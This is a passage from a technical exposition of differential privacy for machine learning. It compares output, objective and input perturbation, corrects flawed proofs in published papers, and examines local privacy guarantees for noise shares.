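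The general bounds also favour objective perturbation. By strong convexity, the value of J at a point where its gradient has length g is at most g²/(2Λ) above the minimum, so the tilt raises J by at most ‖b‖²/(2n²Λ). The corresponding bound for output perturbation is larger by a factor of roughly (M + Λ)/Λ, which is 251 in the example. The error from the tilt grows only as 1/Λ when Λ shrinks, and balancing it against the error from the penalty gives a total error that falls as 1/n, compared with n^(−2/3) for output perturbation.

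Chaudhuri and colleagues also turned this into a number of records, with the same accuracy target a and failure probability p as for output perturbation. For logistic regression, n must exceed a constant times the largest entry in the relevant column:

| Source of the requirement | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ‖w₀‖²·log(1/p)/a² | ‖w₀‖²·log(1/p)/a² |
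| Noise | d·log(d/p)·‖w₀‖/(aε) | d·log(d/p)·‖w₀‖/(aε) |
| Curvature of the loss | d·log(d/p)·‖w₀‖²/(a^(3/2)ε) | ‖w₀‖²/(aε) |

The curvature requirement for objective perturbation doesn't contain d. It only ensures that the determinants use up no more than half of ε. With the earlier numbers (d = 100, p = 0.05, ‖w₀‖ = 5, a = 0.05 and ε = 1), it is 500 records, compared with 1.7 million for output perturbation. The largest requirement for objective perturbation is then the noise requirement, at 76,000 records. The sampling requirement becomes larger once a falls to about 0.02, where both are roughly 190,000 records. For output perturbation, the sampling requirement became the largest only at about 300 billion records. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, which may differ between the methods, so they are a better guide to how the requirements scale than to actual sample sizes.

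### Experiments on Adult and KDDCup99

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both methods on two public datasets. In Adult, the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After cleaning it had 45,220 records with 105 features. In KDDCup99, the task is to recognise denial-of-service attacks among network connections, and they used a random 70,000 records with 119 features. They trained logistic regression and a support vector machine with Huber loss, and averaged the test error over ten-fold cross-validation and 50 runs of each private algorithm. The table gives the lowest error over eight values of Λ, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0:

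| Training method | Adult, logistic | Adult, SVM | KDDCup99, logistic | KDDCup99, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 15.3% | 15.2% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| Output perturbation | 24.0% | 23.8% | 3.0% | 0.92% |
| Objective perturbation | 21.6% | 20.5% | 1.1% | 0.64% |

On the Adult dataset, always answering "no" gives an error of about 25%, and non-private logistic regression lowers that by nearly ten percentage points. Objective perturbation achieves about a third of that improvement and output perturbation about a tenth. On KDDCup99, where always answering "no" is wrong about 20% of the time, both private methods are useful.

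Two things weaken the evidence. The experiments use the Λ with the lowest measured error, and the stated ε does not include the privacy cost of that choice, which makes both methods look better than they are. Also, at small Λ, logistic regression with objective perturbation is wrong on 82% of Adult records. Noise that is equally likely to point either way should give an average error of at most about 50%, so the runs may have shared the same random draws.

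A further test on KDDCup99 took tuning into account. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a model for each of five values of Λ, each on a separate batch of 60,000 to 120,000 records, then chose among the five with a private procedure. Objective perturbation had lower error than output perturbation at every batch size, for both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. The Adult dataset was too small for this test.

### Gaussian noise

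In 2012 Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, replaced the noise of Chaudhuri and colleagues with Gaussian noise. The three had earlier helped to find the error in the 2008 proof. In their version each entry of b has variance

σ² = G²(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε²

and the objective carries an additional ridge penalty of strength at least 2M/ε on the sum of the losses, or 2M/(nε) in the notation of J. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this gives σ ≈ 10G.

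Combining this variance with the bound ‖b‖²/(2n²Λ) and adding the penalty's own cost gives an expected excess empirical risk of at most

dσ²/(2n²Λ) + (Λ/2)‖w₀‖²,

where w₀ is now the best non-private model. The best Λ is σ√d/(n‖w₀‖), and the bound becomes ‖w₀‖σ√d/n. Since σ is proportional to 1/ε, the error is of order √d/(εn), whereas Kifer and colleagues give an order of d·log d/(εn) for the earlier noise. They also show that the error can be smaller by a further factor of roughly √d if the average loss is strongly convex near its minimum.

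Their neighbouring datasets differ in that one has a record the other lacks, so σ has to be about twice as large under the definition used so far.

Kifer and colleagues also allow constraints on w and penalties with corners, such as the sum of absolute values, which Chaudhuri and colleagues had to exclude. They approximate such a problem by a sequence of smooth ones, each of which the earlier proof covers. They then prove that if a sequence of private algorithms converges for every dataset and every draw of the noise, its limit is also private. The additional ridge penalty remains, so the released model minimises a slightly different function.

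Their Gaussian proof had a gap that went unnoticed for about a decade. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024) repaired it in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, and Agarwal and others found the gap independently. Comparing two Gaussian densities involves the product b·g, where g is the change in gradient caused by one record. In output perturbation, the shift is fixed before the noise is drawn, so the product is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable. In objective perturbation, g is the gradient at w, which depends on b. For a general loss, g could line up with the noise, making b·g as large as G‖b‖, which grows with √d.

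For linear models, g always lies along a feature vector, which doesn't depend on the noise. Only the size of g can vary with b, and it is at most G. The privacy loss then depends on |b·x| rather than the length of b, so it doesn't depend on the dimension. Kifer and colleagues assumed only that each record's curvature matrix has rank one, while the proof by Redberg and colleagues explicitly assumes the linear form.

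Redberg and colleagues also reduced the noise. They proved that no analysis can allow less noise than the Gaussian mechanism needs for sensitivity G, because objective perturbation reduces to that mechanism when the loss is linear in w, much as it does for the average. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that minimum is 3.73G. For the logistic regression with 10,000 records and Λ = 0.001, their formula gives about 4G, less than half the 10G that the 2012 algorithm of Kifer and colleagues adds.

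Such differences can determine which method looks better. Wang and colleagues built confidence intervals for models trained with each method. Objective perturbation gave shorter intervals under pure privacy (δ = 0), but output perturbation gave much shorter ones under concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition that suits Gaussian noise. For the second comparison, they had switched output perturbation to Gaussian noise but kept the original noise for objective perturbation. With several dozen parameters, a Gaussian noise vector is several times shorter, so the reversal is weak evidence about where it is best to add the noise.

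### When there are as many parameters as records

Bounds such as √d/(εn) leave out a constant factor and are of little use to an analyst when d is close to n. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, calculate the error itself, to within a factor that tends to 1, as d and n grow in a fixed ratio r = d/n. They assume that labels follow a linear model plus random error, and that features behave like independent random signs.

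Their formula for regression simplifies if the loss is close to squared loss and the penalty is close to zero. Let s² be the variance of the label errors and ν² the variance of each entry of b. For r below 1, the mean squared error per parameter, with features of length 1, is

r·s²/(1 − r) + r²·ν²/(1 − r)³.

The ν² term is the price of privacy. At r = 0.1 the formula gives 0.11s² + 0.014ν², at r = 0.5 it gives s² + 2ν², and at r = 0.9 it gives 9s² + 810ν². Once there are more parameters than records the error is infinite for any ν above zero, because some directions then have no curvature to resist the tilt. A substantial penalty is essential in that regime. (The formula is a limit. Squared loss without a bound on G has no privacy guarantee.)

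Without noise, the training error falls to zero when d exceeds n, since the model can fit every record. With noise, it peaks sharply near d = n. Simulations on synthetic data matched the predictions.

Dwork and colleagues found that output perturbation has lower average error in some settings and objective perturbation in others. This qualifies the advice of Chaudhuri and colleagues to use objective perturbation whenever the loss meets its conditions. A fair comparison holds both methods to the same ε and δ, so the result also depends on the privacy bound used to set each method's noise. Output perturbation with the Gaussian mechanism has an exact condition for how much noise it needs. Objective perturbation has only upper bounds, and a loose bound makes it add more noise than necessary. Replacing the 2012 bound with the one by Redberg and colleagues can cut the variance of its noise to about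 a sixth.

### Solvers that stop short of the minimum

The proof recovers b from w using the fact that the gradient is exactly zero at the released model. A real solver stops slightly early, so the equation b = −n∇J(w) fails and the correspondence between noise and model no longer holds. Output perturbation has a similar problem, but a slightly larger sensitivity fixes it there.

Iyengar and others proposed a remedy in 2019, called approximate minima perturbation. The database minimises the perturbed objective until the norm of the gradient is below some tolerance γ, then adds a little Gaussian noise to the answer. Redberg and colleagues give a simple proof that this is private. They treat the database as releasing both the exact minimiser and the difference between it and the solver's answer. Objective perturbation protects the minimiser. The difference has norm at most γ/Λ by strong convexity,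 so its sensitivity is at most 2γ/Λ, and the Gaussian mechanism protects it. The published model is the sum of these two releases, so it is private by post-processing.

The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on which solver the database uses, so the database can try any number of solver settings on the perturbed objective without further privacy loss. Noisy gradient descent, the standard method for private deep learning, loses some privacy with every learning rate it tries. Redberg and colleagues compared the two methods on classification tasks with δ = 0.00001, averaging ten trials. On the Adult dataset at ε = 0.1, approximate minima perturbation classified 81.4% of test cases correctly. Noisy gradient descent reached 78.3% when the privacy loss from tuning its learning rate counted towards ε, and 81.6% when it didn't. At ε = 8 the three results were within 0.6 percentage points of one another.

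The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of approximate minima perturbation, because the candidate learning rates for noisy gradient descent spanned seven orders of magnitude. Many of these rates had little chance of working well, and a narrower range would have reduced the tuning needed.

*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, October 2026) removes the second addition of noise. Watkins and Arora run ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed objective from a fixed starting point and release the result after N steps. They prove that, after enough steps, noise vectors and released models again correspond one to one, except for rare, very large draws of the noise, which they count towards δ. The argument about densities and determinants then works much as before, with correction terms that shrink geometrically in N. In addition to the usual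 conditions, the proof requires a limit on how fast the loss's curvature changes, which logistic regression satisfies.

In one example, a logistic regression with 10,000 parameters is trained on a million records, with Λ = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10 for each entry of b. The theorem requires 1,319 steps. With 1,500 steps, the model is private at ε = 1 with a δ of about 0.00000005. A finer calculation gives a δ below 0.0000001 after 519 steps. The noise adds at most 0.0001 to the expected training objective, far less than the bound of 0.059 on the sampling error.

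The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to (M + Λ)/Λ, so weak penalties make the method slow. Every step also uses all the records, whereas approximate minima perturbation works with faster solvers. The starting point must not depend on the noise. Watkins and Arora construct a case in which gradient descent starts at a multiple of the noise vector and, with one step size, the noise cancels exactly. The database would then publish a deterministic function of the records, with no privacy.

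### Randomising the curvature

Except in special cases such as the average, all the versions so far need a bound G on the gradient at every w the method might release. For linear regression, this means confining w to a region, and the noise then grows with the size of the region. With features of length at most 1 and labels between −1 and 1, a region of radius R gives G = R + 1.

Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, avoid this by making the penalty random as well. They choose a public point c, such as zero, and add to the sum of the losses

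a·(w − c) + (τ²/2)(w − c)ᵀW(w − c),

where a is a Gaussian vector, W a random matrix with positive curvature in every direction, and τ² sets the strength of the penalty. The gradients of different records need to be close to one another only at c. At c = 0 the gradient of squared loss is −yx, so in the regression above any two records' gradients differ by at most 2, however large the region is.

The vector a hides how one record changes the total gradient at c. The rest of the record's effect on the gradient is zero at c and grows at most in proportion to the distance from c. A small change in W would have the same effect on the minimiser, so the randomness of W can hide this remainder. The argument assumes a smooth loss instead of a bounded gradient. If the solver stops early, adding a little Gaussian noise to its answer masks the error, as in approximate minima perturbation.

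Cortild and Cartis tested the method on linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters, enlarging the permitted region step by step. Empirical risk grew with the region under the usual linear tilt but stayed stable under the random quadratic.

The method's drawback is its large ridge penalty. Cortild and Cartis build W by multiplying a d × m matrix of standard normal numbers by its transpose, with m at least d + 2, so on average W is m times the identity matrix. Their condition on τ² then makes the average ridge penalty more than d times the minimum that Kifer and colleagues require. With many parameters, this penalty can pull the model far towards c unless n is large or c is a good guess.

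## Input perturbation: each contributor adds a share of the noise

In both output and objective perturbation, the database adds the noise. Contributors can add it themselves instead, because independent normal variables sum to a normal variable whose variance is the sum of theirs. In the averaging example, output perturbation is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 to the total of the 10,000 numbers and then dividing by 10,000. If each person instead adds an independent normal draw with a standard deviation of 4.84/√10,000, or about 0.048, to their own number, the noise in the total has the same distribution.

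Ana might draw −0.031 and send 0.569 instead of 0.6. The database averages the 10,000 messages as though they were the original numbers and publishes, say, 0.3127. This value has exactly the distribution it would have under output perturbation, 0.3124 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.00048, so the model privacy is the same. The database never receives Ana's 0.6, but it does receive a number close to it, so she is much less protected against the database than against the model user, who sees only the published average.

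Ana's draw is a noise share, the part of the total noise that one contributor adds. Each share is sized so that all n shares sum to the noise required for the model, so shares shrink as more people take part. With a million contributors, each share's standard deviation would be under 0.005. Because the size of a share depends on n, everyone has to know n before anyone sends a message.

Defining neighbouring datasets by replacement suits this arrangement because replacing Ana's record leaves all 10,000 shares of the noise in place. Removing her record would also remove her share, making the total noise very slightly smaller.

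### Regression with noisy records

Fukuchi and colleagues used noise shares to train regression models. Their scheme applies to losses of the form

ℓ(w, (q, p)) = ½(q·w)² − p·w,

where each contributor computes the vectors q and p from his or her own record. Squared loss has this form, since

½(w·x − y)² = ½(x·w)² − (yx)·w + ½y²,

and the last term does not depend on w. For linear regression, then, q = x and p = yx. For the average, q = 1 and p = z.

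Training takes one message from each contributor:

1. The parties agree on ε, δ, n and the bounds G and M, which determine two variances, σ² and τ².
2. Contributor i computes qᵢ and pᵢ, adds independent normal noise to every entry, with variance τ²/n for qᵢ and σ²/n for pᵢ, and sends the noisy pair to the database.
3. The database minimises the average loss over the noisy pairs, as it would with ordinary records, and publishes the minimiser.

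The variances come from the theorem of Kifer and colleagues on objective perturbation with Gaussian noise. The scheme takes σ² from the theorem's random linear term. It sets τ² to 2M/ε, the strength of the theorem's ridge penalty on the sum of the losses, so that the noise on the qᵢ can replace the penalty. Each record contributes the curvature matrix qqᵀ, so the bound M means that ‖q‖² is at most M.

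### What the noise does to the objective

Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the shares that contributor i adds to qᵢ and pᵢ. Let v be the sum of all the vᵢ, and let Q and U be the matrices with n rows whose i-th rows are qᵢ and uᵢ. Multiplying out the sum of the noisy losses gives the sum of the original losses plus three terms:

−v·w + ½‖Uw‖² + (Qw)·(Uw).

Each entry of v has variance σ², so −v·w is the same random linear term that the database adds in objective perturbation.

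The term ½‖Uw‖² acts like a ridge penalty. For any fixed w, the n entries of Uw are independent normal variables with variance τ²‖w‖²/n, so their squares sum to about τ²‖w‖². With 10,000 contributors, the sum typically varies by 1.4% around that value.

Other methods add this random penalty on purpose. Ridge regression gives the same answer as ordinary regression on a dataset with d extra, fixed data points. *Private Approximations of the 2nd-Moment Matrix Using Existing Techniques in Linear Regression* (2015) replaces these fixed points with slightly more than d random points that are independent of the data. The random matrix in the quadratic objective perturbation of Cortild and Cartis has the same distribution as UᵀU, up to scale and the number of rows. In both methods the random rows are separate from the records, so the objective contains no product of data and noise.

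Input perturbation adds the random rows to the records themselves, which creates the cross term (Qw)·(Uw). This term averages to zero, but its size depends on the data, and Fukuchi and colleagues estimate that size incorrectly in their privacy proof.

### Why the loss must be quadratic

The scheme relies on the noise in the messages becoming a tilt with the same distribution for every dataset. In the quadratic loss, p appears only in the term −p·w, so each contributor's noise vᵢ enters the tilt with full weight, whatever the records and w are.

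With logistic loss, however, the amount of noise depends on the records. If a contributor replaces x by x + u, the loss changes, to first order, by −s·y(u·w), where s is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives a record's correct label 99% probability, then s = 0.01, and the contributor's noise enters the loss at a hundredth of its strength. If this holds for most records, the total noise is far below what privacy requires.

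*Input Perturbation* (2020) proposes adding less noise to raw records, for a more general class of losses. This smaller amount cannot work for every loss in such a class. In the averaging example, the exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism requires the published value to have noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.00037, so independent shares need a standard deviation of at least 0.037 each. The 2020 scheme adds less noise than this, so its guarantee fails for the average if contributors draw their noise independently.

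### The two theorems

Fukuchi and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the noisy objective is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so the model user learns no more about Ana than if a trusted database had trained the model with objective perturbation. They also prove that the excess empirical risk falls as 1/n, the same rate as for objective perturbation. The difference between the two methods' objectives falls faster, as 1/n^1.5.

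Together, the theorems would mean that a large enough group of contributors could add the noise themselves, instead of the database adding it, without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

### The mistake in the privacy proof

The ratio of determinants in objective perturbation stays close to 1 only if the objective has enough curvature in every direction. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore try to show that the noise supplies that curvature. For the ridge-like term, they use Laurent and Massart's tail bounds on sums of squared normal variables, and this step is sound.

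For the cross term they need to know how large Q can be. Let ‖Q‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last line of their lemma says that ‖Q‖ is at most √d·M. But the only assumption is that each single row satisfies ‖qᵢ‖² ≤ M, and Q has n rows, so all that follows is

‖Q‖² = Σᵢ ‖qᵢ‖² ≤ nM, and hence ‖Q‖ ≤ √(nM).

The bound in the lemma does not grow with n, while the true value can grow as √n. If q = 1 for all 10,000 contributors, the bound is 1 but the true value is 100.

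This mistake matters because each entry of U has standard deviation τ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. If Q stayed the same size, the cross term would also shrink as 1/√n and be negligible for large n. But Q grows as √n, so the cross term stays the same size however many people contribute.

The case q = 1 shows how much this can affect the curvature. With M = 1 and ε = 1, τ² is 2 and the curvature of the noisy sum is

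Σᵢ (1 + uᵢ)² = n + 2Σᵢuᵢ + Σᵢuᵢ².

The last sum is very close to 2. The middle term is normal with standard deviation 2√2, or 2.83, for every n, so the noise contributes about 2 + 2.83z, where z is a standard normal variable. The proof requires this contribution to be at least about 2, but it is below 2 half the time and negative 24% of the time, in which case the noise reduces the curvature. Under the bound in the lemma, the random part would have been 0.028z at n = 10,000.

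The mistake does no damage in the averaging example, because everyone's q is 1 and doesn't need hiding. If contributors added noise to q anyway, the published average would typically move by a further 0.0001, about a fifth of the noise from the shares on p.

### Repairing the proof

The theorem is still nearly true, because the determinant argument of Kifer and colleagues depends on the smallest curvature of the whole objective in any direction, including curvature from the data. They count only the penalty because in the worst case the data contribute no curvature. In the example with q = 1, the noise may contribute −1, but the total curvature is then 9,999 and the requirement is 2.

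The same thing happens in general, because the cross term can only be large where the data already supply a lot of curvature. Take a direction w of length 1 and let C = ‖Qw‖² be the data's curvature in that direction. The cross term changes the curvature by 2τ√(C/n)·z. If z = −t, the data and the cross term together contribute

C − 2tτ√(C/n),

which is lowest when C = t²τ²/n, where it equals −t²τ²/n. With 10,000 contributors, even a six-standard-deviation draw takes away only 0.4% of the τ² that the ridge-like term supplies.

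This holds for one direction at a time, and the proof needs all directions at once. As w varies, the vectors Qw fill at most d of the n available dimensions. The data therefore cannot cancel the part of Uw that lies in the other n − d dimensions, and a standard bound on random normal matrices says how long that part must be. Except with probability e^(−t²/2), the curvature of the noisy sum is at least

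τ²(√(n−d) − √d − t)²/n

in every direction, whatever the records are. For 10,000 contributors, 10 parameters and t = 6, this is 82% of τ². The shortfall is of order √(d/n) and disappears as n grows.

A further correction is needed because the database trains on the noisy records. If Ana's record changes, the objective changes by the difference between two noisy records, and her share uᵢ may have made both longer than the bounds M and G allow. Her share typically has length τ√(d/n), so the bound on her record's curvature rises from M to about (√M + τ√(d/n))². In a region of radius R, the bound on her gradient rises from G by up to (2τ√(Md/n) + τ²d/n)·R. Both corrections are again of order √(d/n).

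The remaining difficulty is that the noise and the minimiser are dependent. Redberg and colleagues repaired this gap for objective perturbation, but their repair needs a gradient that always points along x. In input perturbation this condition fails even for linear regression, because q = x and p = yx point along the same line only until Ana adds her share of the noise to q.

The gradient of Ana's noisy loss, (q·w)q − p, still lies in the plane that q and p span. For the proof, one can treat all the shares on the qᵢ as fixed and known, since they do not depend on v. The plane is then fixed before anyone draws v, and only the part of v inside the plane affects the privacy loss. The length of that part exceeds σt with probability exactly e^(−t²/2), for any d. Kifer and colleagues allow the same probability for a single direction, so their variance does not have to grow with d. When Ana's record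 is replaced, the old and new gradients each lie in their own plane, and using 2G in place of G in Kifer and colleagues' formula covers both.

For example, a linear regression might have 10,000 contributors, 10 parameters, features of length at most 1, labels between −1 and 1, and w confined to a ball of radius 1. Then M = 1 and G = 2. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, τ² is 2 and σ is about 40. In the original argument, the determinants use 0.5 of the privacy budget and the noise densities use the other 0.5. In the repaired argument, which accounts for the shortfall in curvature and the longer noisy records, these shares rise to about 0.57 and 0.56. The scheme is private at an ε of about 1.14 instead of 1, and δ rises by 0.00000003 to allow for extreme draws.

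These figures are for the worst possible dataset. If the feature vectors have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, the data add a curvature of about 1,000 in every direction, and the determinants use almost none of the budget. Contributors who want a guarantee for every dataset can add slightly larger shares of noise.

The repaired argument also shows that only the shares on p hide a record from the model user. It treats the shares on q as known, so the model would be just as private if everyone published them. Contributors add noise to q only to keep their features from the database. A database that already knew the exact qᵢ could drop the shares on q and use an ordinary ridge penalty of strength 2M/(nε), which would avoid the cross term.

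### What the cross term costs in accuracy

The accuracy theorem relies on the same lemma and needs a similar correction. Suppose the noisy objective differs from the original by at most e at every w in the permitted region. If ŵ minimises the noisy objective and w₀ the original, then switching from one objective to the other changes the value by at most e at each of these two points, so the excess empirical risk of ŵ is at most 2e.

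What remains is to estimate how far each noise term can move the average loss. In a region of radius R, rough upper limits are as follows. The last column uses the regression with 10,000 contributors:

| Noise term | Effect on the average loss | Value in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, from the shares on p | σ√d·R/n | 0.013 |
| Ridge-like term, from the shares on q | τ²R²/(2n) | 0.0001 |
| Cross term, from the data and the shares on q | 2τ√(Md)·R²/n | 0.0009 |

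All three fall as 1/n, so the excess empirical risk also falls as 1/n. The main claim of the accuracy theorem therefore still holds, but the claim about the gap to objective perturbation does not. Under the lemma's bound on ‖Q‖, the cross term in this regression would be about 0.00003 and would shrink by a factor of 1,000 if the number of contributors grew a hundredfold. It actually shrinks by a factor of 100, the same as the tilt.

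Input perturbation keeps a small, constant disadvantage. In the regression, the limit on the cross term is about 7% of the limit on the tilt, for any number of contributors. The disadvantage is smaller still at smaller ε, because the tilt grows as 1/ε and the cross term only as 1/√ε. An analyst satisfied with objective perturbation's accuracy would hardly notice the difference. The wrong rate is still worth correcting, because it implies that with enough contributors, their noise adds no more error than the database's would.

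The limit on the cross term is also pessimistic for most data, because it assumes that all the qᵢ point in nearly the same direction. If they are spread evenly over all d directions, Σᵢ(qᵢ·w)² is smaller by a factor of d, and the cross term is smaller by a factor of about √d.

### The census experiments

Fukuchi and colleagues tested the scheme on census data with 3.8 million records. They trained linear and logistic regression models on between 128 and 2,097,152 records, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, and ran 100 trials.

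With the δ of 0.01 that the experiments used, the formula of Kifer and colleagues sets σ at about 65G for ε = 0.1 and about 7G for ε = 1. The tilt is divided by n, so with 128 records and ε = 0.1 the noise on each entry of the average gradient is about half as large as the biggest gradient a single record can have, which leaves hardly any usable signal. With 2,097,152 records at the same ε, the noise is about 0.00003G.

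It is more useful to compare the noise with the error from having only a sample of the population, which falls as 1/√n. For a model with 10 parameters, the two are roughly equal at 43,000 records when ε = 0.1 and at 460 records when ε = 1. The dataset sizes in the experiments fall on both sides of these points. At the largest size and ε = 0.1, the noise is only about a seventh of the sampling error, so a private model should predict almost as well as an ordinary one.

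The δ of 0.01 is far too large for such datasets. An algorithm that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ is (0, δ)-differentially private, as the privacy blog Ted is writing things points out. At δ = 0.01, it would publish all the census records in one run out of a hundred. The earlier algorithm, which publishes each record with probability δ, would expose about 21,000 people per run at the largest dataset size. The scheme does neither, but its guarantee is very weak because these algorithms also satisfy it.

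Even at the smallest size, δ exceeds 1/n, which is 0.0078 for 128 records. Kifer and colleagues use a much stricter standard, writing that a guarantee with δ below 1/n² has nearly the same meaning as one with δ = 0. At 2,097,152 records, this standard would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and make σ about 2.3 times as large. The extra noise would be tolerable with so many records, so the large δ was unnecessary where it was most dangerous. With a few hundred records and ε = 0.1, accuracy would have been poor either way.

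The logistic regression results raise a separate problem. Logistic loss is not quadratic, so Fukuchi and colleagues had to approximate it. Writing m for y w·x, which is positive when the prediction is correct, the standard quadratic approximation around m = 0 is

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

This corresponds to q = x/2 and p = yx/2. The approximation is accurate for low-confidence predictions, with an error of at most 0.07 when m is between −2 and 2, but it becomes very inaccurate outside that range. At m = 4, the prediction is correct and very confident, and the true loss is 0.02, but the approximation gives 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Training on it therefore pulls the model away from confident correct answers.

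Unlike the error from the noise, this error does not go away as more records are collected. The utility theorem compares the private model with the best model for the approximate loss, and the best model for the actual logistic loss may be better than both. Restricting w to a small region limits the error. With features of length 1 and a radius of 2, for example, every prediction stays in the range where the approximation is accurate. However, the restriction also rules out models that separate the classes sharply.

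Neither kind of experiment could have exposed the mistake in the lemma. In the worst case the cross term adds 0.0009 to the objective, compared with 0.013 from the tilt, and the tilt would make it hard to tell a 1/n decrease from a 1/n^1.5 decrease. Measuring prediction accuracy would not detect the effect on privacy.

### Noise shares in other schemes

Noise shares are also used beyond regression. In *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings when the data are spread over n clients, each client adds normal noise with variance σ²/n. Through a protocol called secure summation, the server then receives only the total.

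Such protocols often work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, which normal noise does not fit. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for answering large batches of statistical queries, uses a discrete version of normal noise. Discrete shares do not sum to exactly the right distribution. The error depends on how finely the system rounds, and multiplying all values by 1,000 before rounding makes it too small to show up in 64-bit arithmetic.

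*Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the idea to many noisy sums over random batches of clients. Clients decide for themselves which batches to join, add their shares of the noise, and create dummy entries that disguise how many people took part. The released results have the same distribution as if a trusted party had done all this.

In other recent schemes, each contributor adds the full noise instead of a share. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) resembles the scheme of Fukuchi and colleagues, since each device holds one record and can send a single vector for a regression. But each device adds all the noise that the Gaussian mechanism requires for its own message. For a number between 0 and 1, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this would be 4.84 per person, a hundred times the 0.048 that Ana adds.

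A message needs the full amount of noise if it has to be private by itself. In *Distributed HDMM*, a single client's share is far too small to give differential privacy, and only the sum is large enough. The calculation also allows for dishonest clients who tell the server what noise they drew, since the server can subtract it. The server never sees a single client's message in *DP-Hype* or *Distributed HDMM*, whereas the database receives every message in the scheme of Fukuchi and colleagues.

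## How well the added noise hides a record from the database

Ana's number is 0.6 and the database receives 0.569. The privacy of the published average does not measure how much this message hides. To measure that, we must apply the definition of privacy to the message itself.

### Local differential privacy

A local randomiser is a procedure that turns one record into one message with the help of random numbers. A randomiser R is (ε, δ)-locally differentially private if, for every pair of possible records z and z′ and every set S of messages,

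Pr[R(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(z′) ∈ S] + δ.

This is the earlier definition applied to a dataset with a single record. Any two such datasets are neighbours, so the noise in the message must hide the difference between any two people, however different. In the averaging example, the most different people are someone who never took a sleeping pill and someone who took one every night, so the sensitivity of a message is 1, compared with 0.0001 for the average.

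The formal local model goes back to *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), but statisticians have used one local randomiser, randomised response, since 1965. A person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise, so at ε = 1 the answer is true 73% of the time. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) describes the local model as distorting data at the individual level, before anyone aggregates it.

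Local privacy implies model privacy if the contributors draw their noise independently. When Ana's record changes, only the distribution of her own message changes, by at most the factor e^ε and the allowance δ, so the whole list of messages is (ε, δ)-private. The database computes the model from that list alone, so the model is also private by post-processing. The model is usually far more private than each message. If all 10,000 people added noise with a standard deviation of 4.84, each message would have a local ε of 1, and the average of the messages would have an ε below 0.01.

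The noise draws need to be independent. If everyone added the same draw from that distribution, each message on its own would still have a local ε of 1. But the shared draw would cancel in the variance of the 10,000 messages, so a database that published this variance would reveal the exact variance of the original numbers.

Privacy for the published model does not imply local privacy. Output and objective perturbation belong to what Fioretto and colleagues call the central model, in which the database holds the raw records. The published average may have an ε of 1, but Ana sends the database her exact value, 0.6, so her message has no finite ε. Noise shares give protection somewhere between the central model and full local privacy.

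### The guarantee for noise shares

Fukuchi and colleagues state a local guarantee for their scheme. In the notation used so far, the pair of noisy vectors that a contributor sends is locally private with δ doubled and

ε_local = 2c√n · (M/τ + G/σ), where c is just above √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

The formula is the usual rule for Gaussian noise, solved for ε and applied twice. The τ term covers the noisy q and the σ term covers the noisy p. The bound on the length of q is √M, which makes no difference when M = 1. The noise has standard deviation τ/√n on each q and σ/√n on each p. It shrinks as more people join, while the differences it has to hide stay the same size, so ε_local grows as √n. For the average, where only p needs hiding, the same rule gives 4.84/0.0484 = 100.

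The usual rule is valid only for ε up to about 1. Fukuchi and colleagues include this restriction in their proof but ignore it in their corollary. In *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculated that at δ = 0.00001 the rule happens to work up to ε = 8.43 and fails above that. In the averaging example, the √n formula gives an ε above 8.43 once there are 72 contributors. Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the rule outside its range.

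The log-ratio of the two output densities is (2uΔ + Δ²)/(2σ²), where u is the noise along the line between the two possible values. The term Δ²/(2σ²) does not depend on the draw. For the published average, σ is 4.84Δ and this term is about 0.02, which is negligible. For Ana's message, Δ is 1 and σ is 0.0484, so the term is 213. The log-ratio exceeds 213 whenever u is positive, which happens in half of all draws, so a claim of ε = 100 cannot be right.

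Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition for setting the noise in output perturbation. For a given ε, the worst-case set S contains every output for which the log-ratio of its probability densities under the two records is above ε. The smallest valid δ is the probability of S under one record minus e^ε times its probability under the other. With Gaussian noise, the log-ratio is normally distributed with mean η = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2η, and the two probabilities are the two Φ terms in the paper's formula. The usual rule drops the subtracted term and estimates the other in a way that holds only for small ε. The exact condition applies at every ε and is both necessary and sufficient.

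For Ana's message at ε = 100, this gives a δ above 0.9999999, when the rule is meant to guarantee 0.00001. To bring δ down to 0.00001, ε has to be about 300, which is the mean log-ratio of 213 plus 4.2 times its standard deviation of 20.6.

The mean grows in proportion to 1/σ², and the variance of a noise share is proportional to 1/n, so the mean grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation grows only as √n. In a small group the √n part dominates, and the old formula is nearly right. In a large one the part proportional to n takes over:

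| Contributors | Noise on each message | Local ε, usual rule | Local ε, exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 100 | 300 |
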